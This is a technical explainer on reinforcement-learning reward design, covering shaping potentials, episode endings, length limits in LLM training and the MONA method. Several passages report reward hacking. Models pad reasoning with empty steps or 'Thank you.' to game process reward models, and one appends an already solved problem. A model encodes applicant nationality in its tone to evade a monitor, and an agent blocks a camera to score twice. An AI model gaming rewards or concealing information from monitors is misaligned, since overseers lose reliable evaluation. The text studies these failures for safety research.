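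To repair the taxi's reward, let Φ be 5 while the passenger is aboard and 0 otherwise, including after delivery. Without discounting, a Pickup still brings an extra +5, but every Putdown now costs 5. A round of the loop earns −2, which is what two wasted steps cost in the original task, and the three-square trip earns −5, also as before. With γ = 0.9, the steps in between carry some shaping reward as well, and the sum still comes out at 0:

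| Step | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| first move | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.45 |
| second move | −0.5 | −0.405 |
| third move | −0.5 | −0.3645 |
| Putdown at the destination | 0 − 5 = −5 | −3.2805 |
| Total | | 0 |

The argument for the other half of the theorem uses an environment whose own reward is 0 everywhere, so all policies tie. If F is not the discounted difference of some potential, there are two routes from the same state along which F adds up to different amounts. Adding F gives an agent that can choose between them a reason to prefer one, so the policies no longer tie. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that the result still holds when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, as long as, wherever a state can lead to two others, different actions might lead to them.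 They compare the potential to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the path.

A shaping reward that isn't safe in every environment can still be harmless in a particular one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with such rare rewards that agents usually get a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Earlier methods for making the bonus safe did not improve on the raw bonus there. The paper's method corrects the bonus only when it would change which action is best, and it did better than the raw bonus. In its ideal form, the method needs the optimal values, which a learning agent has to estimate.

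Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to translate any bonus into a potential automatically. However, Forbes and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Behboudian and others showing that the translation can still change the optimal policy.

### The leftover at the end of an episode

Most training episodes are finite, so the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't disappear by itself. For example, in a task without discounting, a delivery might earn +20 and every other step −1, and driving into a garage next to the pickup square might also end the episode. A delivery with three moves is then worth −1 − 3 + 20 = 16, while picking up the passenger and driving into the garage is worth −2. If every state with the passenger aboard, including the garage, has a potential of 20, the delivery is still worth 16 because it ends at a potential of 0, but the trip to the garage ends with a leftover of 20 and is worth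 18.

In 2017, Grześ proposed fixing this by setting the potential of every terminal state to 0. The step into the garage then has a shaping reward of −20, and the trip is worth −2 again. Researchers disagree about what the potential should be when a time limit cuts off an episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also set it to 0. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it unchanged because, after their limit of 324 steps, discounting has shrunk the leftover term to about 4% of the potential. The right choice depends on whether the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as a true end of the episode.

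Setting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode also has a drawback, according to Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. If the only reward comes at the goal, all episodes that miss it have the same return, however close the agent came. Their method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end and trains two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses where to explore, while the other learns from the original reward alone and supplies the final policy. The paper proves that this policy converges to an optimal one.

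### Loops that still carry a reward

Accounts of the theorem often add that no loop can bring a net gain from shaping. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, puts it this way. It is exactly true without discounting, but with a discount it needs a correction. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the discounted sum for a loop of L steps that starts and ends in s₀:

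(γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀)

This is positive whenever the potential is negative, as it is when a designer uses minus the distance to the goal.

Suppose Φ is −5 while the passenger waits and 0 once they are aboard or delivered, with γ = 0.9. Picking the passenger up earns a shaping reward of +5. Putting them down again earns 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, or −4.05 after discounting, so the loop gains 0.95 from shaping. Repeated forever, it gains 0.95/(1 − 0.81) = 5 in total. A taxi that drives straight to the destination also gains 5 from shaping, all of it at the pickup. Looping therefore earns no extra shaping reward, and every wasted step still has a reward of −1, so the theorem holds.

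However, it holds for the discounted return over a whole episode, and many training algorithms also work with shorter stretches and rescaled rewards. This may have mattered in some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's runs. On a grid with a wall in place of the lava, agents that saw only a five-by-five area around them got stuck in loops in 3 of 10 runs with a negative potential and never learned the task. Without shaping, the agents learned it in all 10 runs. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the cause open. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time had collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal, but 2 of 10 runs still failed after they shifted the potential to penalize standing still.

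### What shaping does to learning

Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping amounts to a different starting guess. Take two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward, and its table starts at some values Q₀(s, a). The other receives no shaping reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Let both learn from the same steps. In the first update, the shaped agent's estimate moves by α times

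r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

The unshaped agent's estimate moves by α times

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These updates are equal because Φ(s′) is the same for every action and can move outside the maximum. By induction, all later updates are equal too. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which doesn't affect how the values of the actions in a state compare, so two agents that choose actions by comparing those values behave alike.

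The taxi with Φ = 5 therefore learns as if every table entry for a state with the passenger aboard had started 5 higher. This explains why shaping can speed up learning but can't change the final result of learning with a table. Wiewiora suggests that designers using a table change the starting values instead. He also warns that if the estimates start too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

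An ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state, since the agent would then only have to learn which actions keep the shaped reward at 0. Designers have to approximate this value. Klassen describes an example from the 1999 paper, a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential there is minus the approximate number of steps to the goal, calculated as the distance divided by 0.8.

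Even the ideal potential can fail if it doesn't match the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave it to a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid. When all estimates started at 0, the agent found a good route quickly but took much longer to become reliable. When they started at 1 or −1, it didn't converge within 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, trying an action raises its estimate, so a poor action can look better than untried ones. Adding a constant to the potential of all non-terminal states can correct the mismatch without changing the initial estimates, which is useful with neural networks, but it can also make all terminal states look too good or too bad early in training.

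On the lava grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials. One used the straight-line distance to the goal and the other the length of the shortest path through the gap. With a seven-by-seven view and ten runs each, the results were:

| Shaping | Success at the end of training | Deaths in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 22.5% of episodes |
| straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
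| shortest path | 93% | 28.9% |

The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent to the gap. Its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant here, but clearer with the five-by-five view. The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on learning speed and more than doubled early deaths.

These deaths happen because the potential must be 0 when an episode ends. Both potentials are negative before then, so the agent is rewarded for stepping into the lava as if it had moved to a better state. Halfway to the goal, with the straight-line potential, that step earns about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal, but an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet. These early deaths may be acceptable in a simulator,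 but they would break a real robot.

As a control, Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance and ignored every increase, as in the bicycle case. None of the 20 runs learned the task. The arithmetic behind the deaths and the loops will apply in other settings, but the percentages won't, because these results come from two small tasks and one training algorithm.

A potential may also change during training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own value estimates as the potential, which helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, while many current systems keep revising their guidance as they learn.

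### Scoring single steps of reasoning

Language models also learn slowly at first when a grader scores only their final answer. To reward partial progress, some researchers train a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of training data for it. People can judge every step, as they did for a dataset called PRM800K, or software can have a model finish a partial solution many times and count how often the answer is right. The automatic labels cost less but are often worse.

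An automatic score like this estimates the chance of success from a given point, so in principle it could serve as a potential. The reward for each step would then be the change in the score, and the rewards would sum to the last score minus the first. The standard return is instead the sum of the scores themselves, so a model can raise it by writing more steps that score well, just as the taxi could by making more pickups.

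Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. On a standard test of finding the first error in a solution, the reward model slightly beat the best previous result. In one response they analyse, three steps of preliminary thinking come before six solution steps, some of them wrong. The reward model correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. But with summed scores, training made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, and the Qwen model learned to write preliminary thinking without solving the problems.

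Their remedy is to judge a chain of reasoning by its weakest step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, because the earlier steps led to it. Steps after the worst one get 0. With invented scores for four steps, the two rules compare as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Return as a sum | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
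| Return as a minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Under the sum, this faulty solution has a positive total, and three more steps at 0.9 would raise it from 1.8 to 4.5. Under the minimum, extra steps can't improve it. Researchers already used the minimum to pick the best of many finished answers, so the change also makes training match that use. In practice Cheng and colleagues multiply each score rᵢ by a weight

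exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

with T = 0.1, which puts most of the weight on the lowest scores, and leave the rest of the training code alone.

Before this training, the model averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had dropped to around 30% by step 80. Training with the minimum score raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on correct final answers alone, and took only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of this gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%, although the combined reward also did best on the two other models tested. The figures for the successful methods come from the best saved version of each model, so they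 somewhat overstate how well those methods perform.

The minimum delays exploitation but doesn't prevent it. At step 270, the model trained on process scores alone began to earn high scores while its answers got worse. Cheng and colleagues link this to empty responses and to irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The reward model scores the steps in order, without access to later ones, so it doesn't penalize a polite sentence even when nothing follows it. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploitation in every experiment that relied on process scores alone.

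Other ways of combining the scores create other loopholes. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the policy wrote more and more steps as its reward rose. Under some existing methods that don't penalise extra steps, the policy instead squeezed the whole solution into one step. When the reward model scored only the response as a whole, the policy failed to solve the problem, then appended a different, already solved problem, for which it received the full reward of 1. No rule for combining scores can correct a reward model that is wrong about the steps themselves, and *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites evidence that process reward models often score text by whether it looks consistent, not by whether each step follows from the ones before.

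## How an episode ends

In Gymnasium's version of the taxi world, an episode can end in two ways. It terminates when the taxi delivers the passenger, because the task is then over and no reward can follow. It is also cut off after 200 steps, a limit the designer chose, even if the taxi is still in the middle of a trip.

The limit might end an episode just as the taxi, with its passenger aboard, moves from four squares away from the destination to three. The move earned −1, and finishing the trip would have added another −4. If the update treats the cut-off as the end of the task, it moves the estimate for the earlier state towards −1. Including the value of the state reached moves the estimate towards −1 − 4 = −5 instead, which is the total reward for completing the trip from the earlier state.

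### Two rules for the last step

Which update is right depends on whether the limit belongs to the task, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain. In a timed match, only what the agent collects before the whistle counts. The value of a state then depends on how much time is left, so the agent's input has to include the remaining time. In other tasks the designer only wants to restart the environment often, so that the agent sees many different situations, and the limit has no bearing on what counts as good behaviour. The two cases need different update targets:

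| | Termination | Time limit | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit belongs to the task | r | r | r + γV(s′, time left) |
| Limit only serves training | r | r + γV(s′) | r + γV(s′) |

Pardo and colleagues call the second rule partial-episode bootstrapping. At a cut-off, a shaping potential should drop to 0 under the first rule and keep its value under the second.

A common mistake is to use the reward r alone as the update target at the time limit when the agent can't observe how much time remains. The same state is then updated toward r if the limit falls there, and toward r plus the discounted value of the next state if it doesn't. Its value estimate settles at an average that is wrong both for the task with the time limit and for the task without it.

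### What the agent learns with and without a clock

The "Last Moment" problem has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for +1. It cannot leave B, and it receives −1 for each step there. In a ten-step episode, jumping immediately gives 1 − 9 = −8, never jumping gives 0, and jumping on the tenth step gives +1. An agent that observes the time step can learn to wait until the last step and then jump. Without that information, the agent cannot tell the ten steps in A apart, and the best it can do is stay there.

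The second test is a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, standing still costs nothing, and an episode lasts at most three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three Q-learning agents on it:

- The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it had time to get there and otherwise stood still.
- The agent with neither a clock nor the corrected update always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time.
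- The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the 50. It had learned a route longer than any of its training episodes.

The second agent's mistake comes from the averaging. The agent correctly values a cell next to the 50 at 49. For cells further out, only about two thirds of the updates include the value of the next cell. With γ = 0.99, the estimate for a cell two moves away is −1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49, or about 31, and the estimates for cells three and four moves away are about 20 and 12. The agent can't reach the 50 from four moves away in a three-step episode, but its estimate there is still well above 0.

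Methods that add up whole episodes, without bootstrapping, avoid this particular leak. They still can't solve the Last Moment problem without a clock.

The same effects appear in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and whose episode ends if it falls. An agent trained on 300-step episodes, with the remaining time included in its input, learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end. This gains a little distance, and the fall comes too late to reduce its reward. The policy is the best one for a 300-step task, but it wouldn't work for a robot that has to keep going.

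For the second purpose, Pardo and colleagues removed the clock and bootstrapped at the cut-off. A robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The result depends on a good estimate V(s′), because V(s′) stands in for everything after the cut-off. The agent therefore needs enough experience of what happens later, which random starting states help to provide.

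### Adding a constant to every reward

The end of an episode also determines whether the absolute size of the rewards matters. Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward for every step, perhaps to make all the rewards positive. In an episode of T steps, the return changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or by cT without discounting. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking of policies stays as it was. If no episode ever ends, every policy gains c/(1 − γ), and again nothing changes. But if the agent's behaviour affects T, the constant favours some policies over others. A positive c rewards long episodes and a negative c rewards short ones.

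In the taxi world with γ = 0.9 and no delivery bonus, the sign of the reward reverses the best policy:

| Reward per step | Drive around for ever | Deliver in six steps |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | about 4.7 |
| −1 | −10 | about −4.7 |

If the taxi receives +1 per step, it never delivers its passenger. A delivery bonus changes this only if it exceeds the discounted sum of the rewards the taxi gives up by ending the episode, which is γ/(1 − γ) at the moment of delivery. This sum is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, so Dietterich's bonus of 20 would be enough in the first case but not in the second.

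A reward of −1 per step has its own weakness, since it encourages the agent to end the episode in any way it can. If driving into a garage two steps away also ends the episode, the garage is worth −1.9 and the delivery −4.7, so without a delivery bonus the taxi parks instead of making the delivery. Researchers call the tendency towards long episodes survival bias and the tendency towards short ones termination bias. Survival bias is useful when the task is to keep a pole upright.

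### The same bias in imitation learning

This can happen even when nobody adds a constant on purpose. In imitation learning, the agent receives recordings of an expert instead of a reward function. A popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given step came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent's reward is higher the more its steps resemble the expert's. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that both formulas leave the reward after the end of an episode at 0, so the first favours surviving and the second favours stopping.

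They show this with three states: a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start through the middle to the goal in two steps. An agent goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. The move from start to middle makes up half of the steps in both behaviours, so the best possible discriminator gives it D = ½. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D = ⅔. The expert never steps back, so D = 0 for that move. With the positive formula, natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the reward is 0.69 for moving from start to middle, 1.10 for the final move and 0 for stepping back. The detour therefore has a higher return (2.44) than the expert's path (1.78).

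An experiment with Hopper shows how much of the apparent imitation can come from the reward's sign alone. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator's output at D = 0.5, so the reward was +0.69 at every step. This reward carried no information about the expert, yet the agent reached about a third of the expert's score, because the task is mostly staying upright. It also scored higher than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

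*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* learns a reward for the end of an episode instead of assuming that the end is worth 0. The software adds an absorbing state after the last step, as in the older convention that White replaced, and the discriminator learns a reward for being there. Because the discriminator rewards behavior that resembles the expert's, reaching this state early earns a good reward if the expert finishes quickly and a poor one if the expert keeps going. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, the positive formula failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

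This correction gives all endings the same absorbing state. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, object that many tasks can also end in failure. In one of their grid worlds, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red door was opened first. If much of the return comes from being in the absorbing state, the return depends little on how the agent got there. In their tests with several kinds of ending, agents trained with either the corrected method or the always-negative reward settled on poor policies. Jena and colleagues recommend log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had criticised this formula because an untrained agent is easy to tell from the expert, so its early rewards are mostly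 negative and it learns to end the episode. The two papers tested different kinds of task, and neither formula is neutral in all of them.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of small diagnostic tasks, two of which quickly check software for this problem. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until ten steps are up or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep alternating in the first and end the episode early in the second. Over 15 runs each, two published implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third implementation did the reverse. A researcher who tested only on Hopper could easily mistake a bias towards continuing the episode for good imitation.

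### Discounting as a chance of ending

A discount factor can represent a random ending. Suppose rewards are not discounted, but after every step the episode continues with probability γ and otherwise stops. The agent receives a reward k steps later only if the episode continues k times, which has probability γᵏ. Its expected return is therefore the same as if the task never stopped and rewards were discounted by γ per step. At γ = 0.99, such episodes last 100 steps on average.

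In the constant-shift formula, the factor (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) is the expected number of steps before the random ending or step T, whichever comes first. For the six-step delivery at γ = 0.9, it is about 4.7 steps.

In White's scheme, then, a transition with a discount of 0 is certain to end the episode, and one with a discount between 0 and 1 might end it.

### Tasks that never end

Some tasks have no natural end, and treating them as ending at random may describe them poorly. The average-reward criterion needs no end and scores a policy by its long-run average reward per step. For example, suppose a taxi serves one passenger after another and receives −1 per step plus an extra 20 for each delivery. If a trip takes ten steps, the taxi earns 10 per trip, or 1 per step. If it takes twelve, the taxi earns 8 per trip, or about 0.67 per step. Adding a constant c to every reward raises both averages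 by c, so it doesn't change which policy scores higher.

The average takes no account of anything temporary. A taxi that idles for its first thousand steps has the same long-run average as one that starts work at once. Learning algorithms for this criterion therefore also estimate how much better or worse each state is than the average r̄:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s) ]

This is the earlier update with r̄ subtracted and no discount. In a finite problem, the discounted return multiplied by (1 − γ) approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1, so using a discount close to 1 leads to much the same choices as maximizing average reward.

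A task without an end may still need episodes during training. Pardo and colleagues built such a task, in which a ball pushes a cube to a target and a new target then appears. The only reward is +1 for each target reached. They cut off each training episode after 50 steps, long enough to reach about one target, so that the agent would see enough different situations. In tests of 1,000 steps, an agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off reached far more targets than one that treated the cut-off as the end of the task.

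A simulator can restart with almost no effort, but somebody has to carry a real robot back to its starting place. A robot that learns without resets visits only the states its own behaviour leads to, so it may spend hours in one corner of the room. A mistake it can't undo, such as falling into a pit, stops the learning. One option is to train a second policy that brings the robot back to the start, but that policy needs its own reward and only works where a way back exists.

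### When a person ends the episode

An episode can also end because somebody watching has had enough. A passenger may take over from a self-driving car after several uncomfortable manoeuvres, none of them bad enough alone. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this with a hidden cost for each action in each state. The costs add up to a total C, and the probability that the person stops the agent at a given step is

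1 / (1 + e^(b − C))

where b sets the person's patience. With b = 4, the probability is about 2% when C is 0, 50% when C is 4 and 88% when C is 6.

The agent never observes the costs, but it can estimate them from the steps at which people stop it and the steps at which they don't. Its state must also include the estimated total cost so far, because the same traffic situation is a different state when the passenger is already annoyed. Tennenholtz and colleagues also use the estimate to discount future rewards, weighting each one by the probability that the agent will still be running.

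They tested the method in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, collecting coins annoyed the passenger. In the other, five people had marked when they would stop the car, and a model trained on 512 of these decisions took the passenger's place. The average rewards over five runs were:

| Agent | Coins | Model of human passengers |
|---|---|---|
| standard training | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| fixed penalty for being stopped | 5.9 | 7.4 |
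| learned costs and discount | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| the same, with costs also subtracted from the reward | 6.0 | 11.8 |

Most of these averages had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points between runs, so the ranking is less certain than the size of the gains over standard training. No live person could stop the car during training, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would react to an agent that was adapting to them.

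The rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can only lose reward by being stopped. If the reward were −1 per step, the constant-shift argument would apply in reverse, and the best policy might be to annoy the passenger into ending the trip. Even with positive rewards, the agent gains from anything that makes a stop less likely. Comfortable driving would do this, but so would hiding the discomfort from the passenger, if the agent could.

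### Responses cut off at a length limit

When language models are trained on mathematics or code, the token limit acts as a time limit. A response that hits it usually has no final answer, so the grader can't give credit for reasoning that might have led to one. Methods that compare whole attempts keep no value estimates, so they can't bootstrap from the unfinished text. Designers have mostly either counted the response as a failure or masked it, leaving it out of the update.

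Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem: one is correct, one is wrong, and two reach the length limit before finishing. If the unfinished attempts score 0, like the wrong one, each of their tokens gets an advantage of about −0.6, even where the reasoning is sound. Masking the unfinished attempts gives their tokens an advantage of 0 instead.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularised masking. Its baseline penalised cut-off responses and reached 30% on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems. Masking raised this to 36%. The recipe also has a softer penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer earns +1, so one with 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. Adding the soft penalty raised the score from 38% to 41% in a version that already used masking and another change to the algorithm.

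How much masking helps seems to depend on how tight the length limit is. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model in stages with increasing limits, and compared training with and without masking at each stage. At about 8,000 tokens, some 30% of responses were too long at first, and masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without masking did better, scoring 71.4% against 70.2% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% against 45.1% on a coding benchmark, though the AIME gap isn't much larger than the sampling error of about 0.7 points. The earlier Skywork-OR1 project found no clear benefit even at 8,000 tokens.

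Masking also changes which responses the model prefers. A wrong answer that finishes in time has a negative advantage, while a masked unfinished response has none, so on hard problems training discourages wrong answers but not failing to finish. In *VL Norm* (2025), which used a number puzzle and a small model, neither masking nor the soft penalty helped, and masking produced the longest responses. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that masking every cut-off response made a coding model improve quickly and then get worse. Training was steadier and the final result better when it masked only a fixed share of cut-off responses, excluding those that were already incorrect or had begun to repeat themselves.

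If too many responses hit the limit, masking can stop training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which masking removed most of the batch. The few attempts left for each prompt tended to have the same score, so their advantages were 0 and the reward stopped rising. The cause was not visible in the training log. The fix was to raise the limit so that good long responses could finish.

A designer may also want the limit to be part of the task, because long answers cost money and take time. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only to a response that is correct and within a chosen length. Models adapt to such limits. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses overran a limit of 3,072 tokens early in training, but few did later.

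Cutting long attempts short can also train the model to give up reasoning that it needs on harder problems. To avoid this, *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) applies cuts only to prompts on which every sampled attempt is correct, which would otherwise provide no training signal. The method shortens any attempt that is far longer than the others and grades it again. If the cut removes the answer, the attempt fails, and the model learns to avoid the extra length on a problem it could already solve.

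## How far ahead training rewards the agent for planning

How far ahead a reward can influence what the agent learns depends on the discount factor γ as well as the length of the episode. In a 200-step taxi episode with γ = 0, each move is valued only by its immediate reward, which is −1 whichever way the taxi goes, so training doesn't favour driving towards the passenger. With γ = 1, training credits each move with all the rewards from then up to and including the delivery. Methods that compare a language model's whole attempts also spread credit over the full episode.

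When training credits an action for rewards that come much later, an agent can learn to plan, including plans the designer would reject. The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward hacks by the number of steps they need. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot gets a good rating for agreeing with a user who is wrong. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn the high return only together. Typically, an early action earns nothing but sets up an undeserved reward later. An overseer may find nothing wrong with that early action, even if it makes the evaluation of later ones less reliable.

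A simple example is Camera Dropbox, a small grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole. Each box that goes in earns a reward of 1, and each step earns −0.01. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and the agent can score twice. Suppose the direct route takes 5 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 15. Without discounting, the returns are 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. The move that blocks the camera earns −0.01, like any other move, and is worthwhile only if training credits it with the later reward for the second box.

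### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It cuts off the credit from later rewards and puts an overseer's forecast in its place. In ordinary training, the agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected value of [ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the later steps. Under MONA, it learns to maximise

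r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but must judge the action without observing what it led to. Training then updates that action on the sum of the two numbers and treats the next action separately.

Suppose the agent in Camera Dropbox is five steps from finishing, and each step is scored by its immediate reward plus a forecast of the return that the intended behaviour would earn from the next state. A step towards the hole leaves four more steps, so it scores −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. A step towards the camera leaves six, so it scores −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93. Neither score includes any reward from the second box.

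Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping. MONA removes the later rewards, so its policy depends on the forecast, whereas potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy and any hacks in it. If the forecast equals the later return of an optimal policy, MONA's formula is the Bellman rule for choosing the best action, and the agent still acts optimally. If the forecast equals the later return of some expert, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so MONA can improve on plain imitation.

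The paper also proves that when an agent trained this way picks an action, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a useless action look promising to a human rater.

### Three environments

Two of the test environments use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two steps per episode. Ordinary training and MONA use the same rewards, but only ordinary training also counts the second step's score towards the first step.

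**Writing tests, then code.** The model reads a programming problem, writes ten test cases and then writes a program. A second model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. The program's score is the share of the tests it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, often with the same expected output, which a useless program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good held-out tests. MONA produced better programs despite a lower measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They had to prompt the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it already solved such problems too well to leave room for training, and they think the prompt affected what it explored.

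In the loan-review task, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, the applicant's cash flow points to the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality does so every time. Ordinary training produced scores that are impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never found a mention of it. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably, but described an English applicant with identical figures with suspicion. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

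In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally gave the monitor's penalty the wrong sign, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone. The researchers suspect that the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training, in which case the monitor didn't cause the concealment.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent received credit for and how accurate the forecast was. With a perfect forecast, an agent trained one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents trained over longer spans blocked the camera. Adding noise to the forecast made the one-step agent fail more often, but a somewhat longer span restored good performance. Even with a lot of noise, some setting solved the task without blocking the camera.

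In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at a very low price. The agents explored this kind of collusion but settled on honest bidding under both methods, so the environment gave no usable comparison. Assigning credit over a long span rewards multi-step hacks, but agents don't always discover them or keep using them.

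### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a plan whose value the overseer can't foresee, even if the plan is excellent. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players at the time. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a high-scoring plan that the overseer can't understand may be brilliant or a hack. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA, because monitoring could still catch most hacks and the possible harm was limited.

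MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues can't say how small that is for a very capable agent.

Removing the incentive for a hack doesn't guarantee that the agent won't carry it out. An agent may take the first half of a hack because that step also earns a good immediate score. A shorter planning span also doesn't always mean less reward and fewer hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent trained to plan one step ahead earns 91 and an agent trained to plan two steps ahead earns −91.

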